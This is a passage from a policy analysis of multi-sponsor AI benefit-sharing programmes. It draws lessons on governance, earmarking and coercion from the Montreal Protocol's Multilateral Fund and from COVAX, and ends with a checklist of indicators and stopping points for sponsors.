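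An offer can also be coercive if the recipient can't bear the consequences of refusing it. Paraguay's foreign ministry claimed during the pandemic that China had offered it vaccines if Paraguay broke off relations with Taiwan, as de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (2022). Paraguay was free to refuse, but people might have died without the doses. An AI tool for tax officers gives a sponsor much less of this power than one that keeps a hospital running.

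### Remedies and when they work

Sponsors that disagree about recipients can keep separate funds within one programme. In the example, they could put $40 million into a common fund for Belmora and Costrava and divide the other $60 million equally between three funds of their own. If each sponsor then spent its own fund in proportion to what it still wanted each recipient to get, the totals would match the average in the table. Accountability would improve, because an evaluator could judge the ministry's fund by inspections and the agency's by health outcomes. This works when the sponsors can share staff, purchasing and audits, but not when they all need the same scarce chips, because separate funds don't settle who gets the chips first.

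Giving recipients seats and votes helps most when sponsors need their cooperation. Intelsat tied members' votes to how much they used the system, which suited members who all paid their own way, but the same rule would leave aid recipients with almost no say. Requiring majorities of both sponsors and recipients, as suggested earlier for a shared compute fund, solves that problem, although a donor who dislikes a decision can still fund something else next time.

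Multi-year commitments protect recipients only if sponsors pay early. By March 2026, countries had pledged $817 million to the UN climate fund for loss and damage but had paid in only $446 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Joint programmes are especially exposed because they depend on several sponsors. If each of three sponsors has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one within five years is 79%. Paying the recipient everything at the start would remove that risk, but the earlier race calculation shows why a safety sponsor can't do so. Sponsors can instead deposit the money with a third party, although a deposit can't keep a hosted model running.

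Limits on a sponsor's conditions work when the sponsor wants something specific. A contract can list every ground for suspension, confine the penalty to the part of the programme concerned, and let an arbitrator decide whether the recipient broke the terms. A sponsor motivated by safety could accept all this, but one that is building alliances and hopes to ask for unspecified favours later would lose most of what it was paying for.

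Having several suppliers reduces the cost of leaving any one of them. If portable data and a second provider cut that cost from $50 million to $10 million in the example of the rival packages, the largest demand the country would accept falls from $70 million to $30 million. The suppliers must be independent of each other, which two American cloud providers would not be, because one order from the US government could stop both. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that middle powers supply a smaller share of the world's AI than of its foreign aid, so recipients have fewer alternatives. They suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand better terms. A small country can't do this alone, but it could join a group of buyers.

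### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, and the two groups take turns providing the chair. The committee seeks consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all 14 members voting, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group, so a proposal backed by all seven developed countries but only three developing countries would fail. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the aim is that neither group should dominate.

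Even rivals can work within this structure. According to the Multilateral Fund's membership list, the United States sat on the committee in 2025 as a developed country and China as a developing one. Donors can also pursue some of their own interests, because each may spend up to 20% of its contribution on projects with countries it selects. The committee checks every year that this spending meets the fund's criteria.

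The cap matters because a common fund can correct for only a limited amount of favouritism. If donors earmarked $20 million of the $100 million in the example for Costrava, the committee could still reach the average allocation by giving Costrava only $17 million from the rest. If they earmarked $75 million, Costrava would exceed its share of that allocation even if the committee gave it nothing more.

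The fund has made $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The grants are only part of the reason, because the treaty also restricts trade. In November 2025, for example, its members suspended trade with North Korea in HCFCs, a group of refrigerant gases (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). That penalty is a good model of a limited condition because it covers only the gases in question and the members imposed it together.

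Equal votes on spending haven't given recipients equal power over the size of the fund. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million of unspent money carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed total is therefore 41% to 57% of the estimated need, and 28% below the $965 million that the Multilateral Fund lists for 2024 to 2026.

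Donors had a case for paying less. Australia and the United States argued in July that the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed, and several donors wanted estimates based on the gases countries actually use rather than the maximum the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others wanted the budget to match the experts' figures. The committee approved projects worth $138 million in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's year-end review, *2025* (2025). Three years at that pace would cost about $415 million, well within the new budget. But slow spending may itself be the problem, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called it a missed opportunity. Money paid in advance protects a programme from broken pledges, but unspent money gives donors a reason to pay less next time.

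An AI fund could copy the ozone fund's voting rule more easily than it could recreate the conditions that helped the rule work. The ozone fund's donors and recipients agreed on what the money was for, and experts could estimate the cost of each country's obligations. The invented fund's sponsors don't share a goal, so equal votes might just produce deadlock over the last $40 million.

### COVAX

International health agencies set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered 910 million, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng. By the end of that year, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with more than 75% in high-income ones.

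COVAX's main obstacle was vaccine supply rather than money. It had more than $10 billion in pledges by the end of 2021, according to an independent evaluation published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that managed its purchases. But rich countries had bought early and in bulk, some before COVAX had the cash to sign contracts, and India then halted exports. Manufacturers also failed to deliver some of the doses they owed COVAX under contract. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng found no sign that COVAX had taken legal action, whereas the European Union sued AstraZeneca over delays. An AI fund could face the same problem in a chip shortage. It would need contracts with delivery dates and penalties, and a willingness to enforce them, though even those might not overcome an export ban.

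Donations covered part of the shortfall, supplying 543 million of the 910 million doses. COVAX had asked donors to give early and let independent experts decide who received the doses, but few did. The United States delivered 43% of its pledge in 2021 and the United Kingdom 22%, although Belgium, Denmark and Sweden delivered theirs in full. More than half of the donated doses COVAX delivered arrived in the last six weeks of the year, and many were close to expiry, which made vaccination campaigns hard to plan.

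Donors also wanted to choose the recipients and get the credit. They delivered 30% of donated doses directly, outside COVAX. China, India and Russia gave nothing through COVAX. Japan gave it over $1 billion but sent most of its own spare doses straight to South-East Asia. Donors reportedly earmarked 75% of the donations COVAX had received by October 2021. Some earmarks were loose, such as "for poorer countries", so the figure overstates political favouritism. Others were probably specific, since all of Spain's donated doses went to Latin America until mid-November.

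COVAX could not enforce its principles, and it seems to have tolerated earmarking partly to keep donors from leaving. A stricter rule might have been worth the risk. If the October share held all year, donors earmarked about 407 million of the 543 million doses, leaving COVAX only 136 million to allocate freely. Had it banned earmarks and lost a third of the earmarked doses, it would have received 407 million doses and could have sent them all where the need was greatest. The ban would have done harm if most of those donors had left, so a cap like the Multilateral Fund's would have been safer.

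Recipients had little part in designing COVAX because its founders were in a hurry. Because of that haste, money for refrigeration, staff and transport was not available when the first vaccines arrived. If recipients had had votes, they might have insisted on this money sooner, but that would not have produced more vaccine. Health Policy Watch quotes a critic who blames rich countries' freedom to decide how they joined and how much they bought. A rule against buying outside the scheme might have helped, but it is doubtful that any government facing a deadly epidemic would have signed it.

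The scheme was still valuable to the countries with the least buying power. It supplied 79% of the vaccines that reached low-income countries by the end of 2021, and had distributed nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023, according to the final evaluation, also published by Gavi. Some of those countries would have found other doses without it, so the 79% doesn't measure how much the scheme added to their supply. But a pooled programme can be much better for the poorest recipients than none, even when its sponsors undercut it.

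### A checklist for a running programme

A programme with several motives needs a separate test for each, because success on one can hide failure on another. Before spending anything, sponsors should agree on the indicators and record a baseline for each. They should also pay someone independent to measure them. The stopping points below are suggestions that sponsors can adapt.

| Motive | Indicators | What failure looks like | When to stop or change course |
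|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth | Gain in health, learning or income per dollar, compared with cash; share of users who are poor; share who would have had the service anyway | Many accounts and no measurable gain | A sound trial finds that cash does more good, or a free product does as well |
| Self-determination | Time that local staff can run the service unaided; cost of changing supplier; recipients' share of votes | The recipient owns equipment that foreigners still operate | The local fallback fails two yearly tests in a row: add no new services until it passes |
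| Safety standards | Inspections completed on time; models tested before release | Governments sign rules and don't apply them | A recipient refuses an inspection: withhold the next instalment |
| Less racing | Size and pace of each side's frontier training; benefits delivered on schedule | Both sides take the benefits and speed up | Inspectors find a secret project, or shared technology makes racing more attractive |
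| Collective security | Flaws repaired, not just found; time from warning to response | Warnings pile up and nobody acts on them | The tool helps attackers more than defenders |
| Partnerships | The promised action, compared with its earlier level and with similar countries; contracts renewed without subsidy | Friendly speeches and no change in policy | Two instalments pass without the promised action |
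| A duty to share | Money irrevocably transferred; share spent outside the sponsor's country | Large pledges and small payments | The claim that justified the payments has been met |

Whatever the sponsor's motive, the programme's managers should also record each time a sponsor mentions the benefit while asking for something outside the contract. One such remark may mean little, but repeated remarks suggest that influence is turning into coercion. Recipients should then speed up their search for a second supplier.

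Sponsors should rarely end a whole programme at once. If Costrava gave up its inspections, the ministry could end its payments there while the agency kept funding clinics in Arvania. If the agency found that an AI tool was no better than cash, it should give the clinics enough notice to return to their old system, and pay for the move. But if a tool is harming patients, the sponsor should withdraw it immediately.
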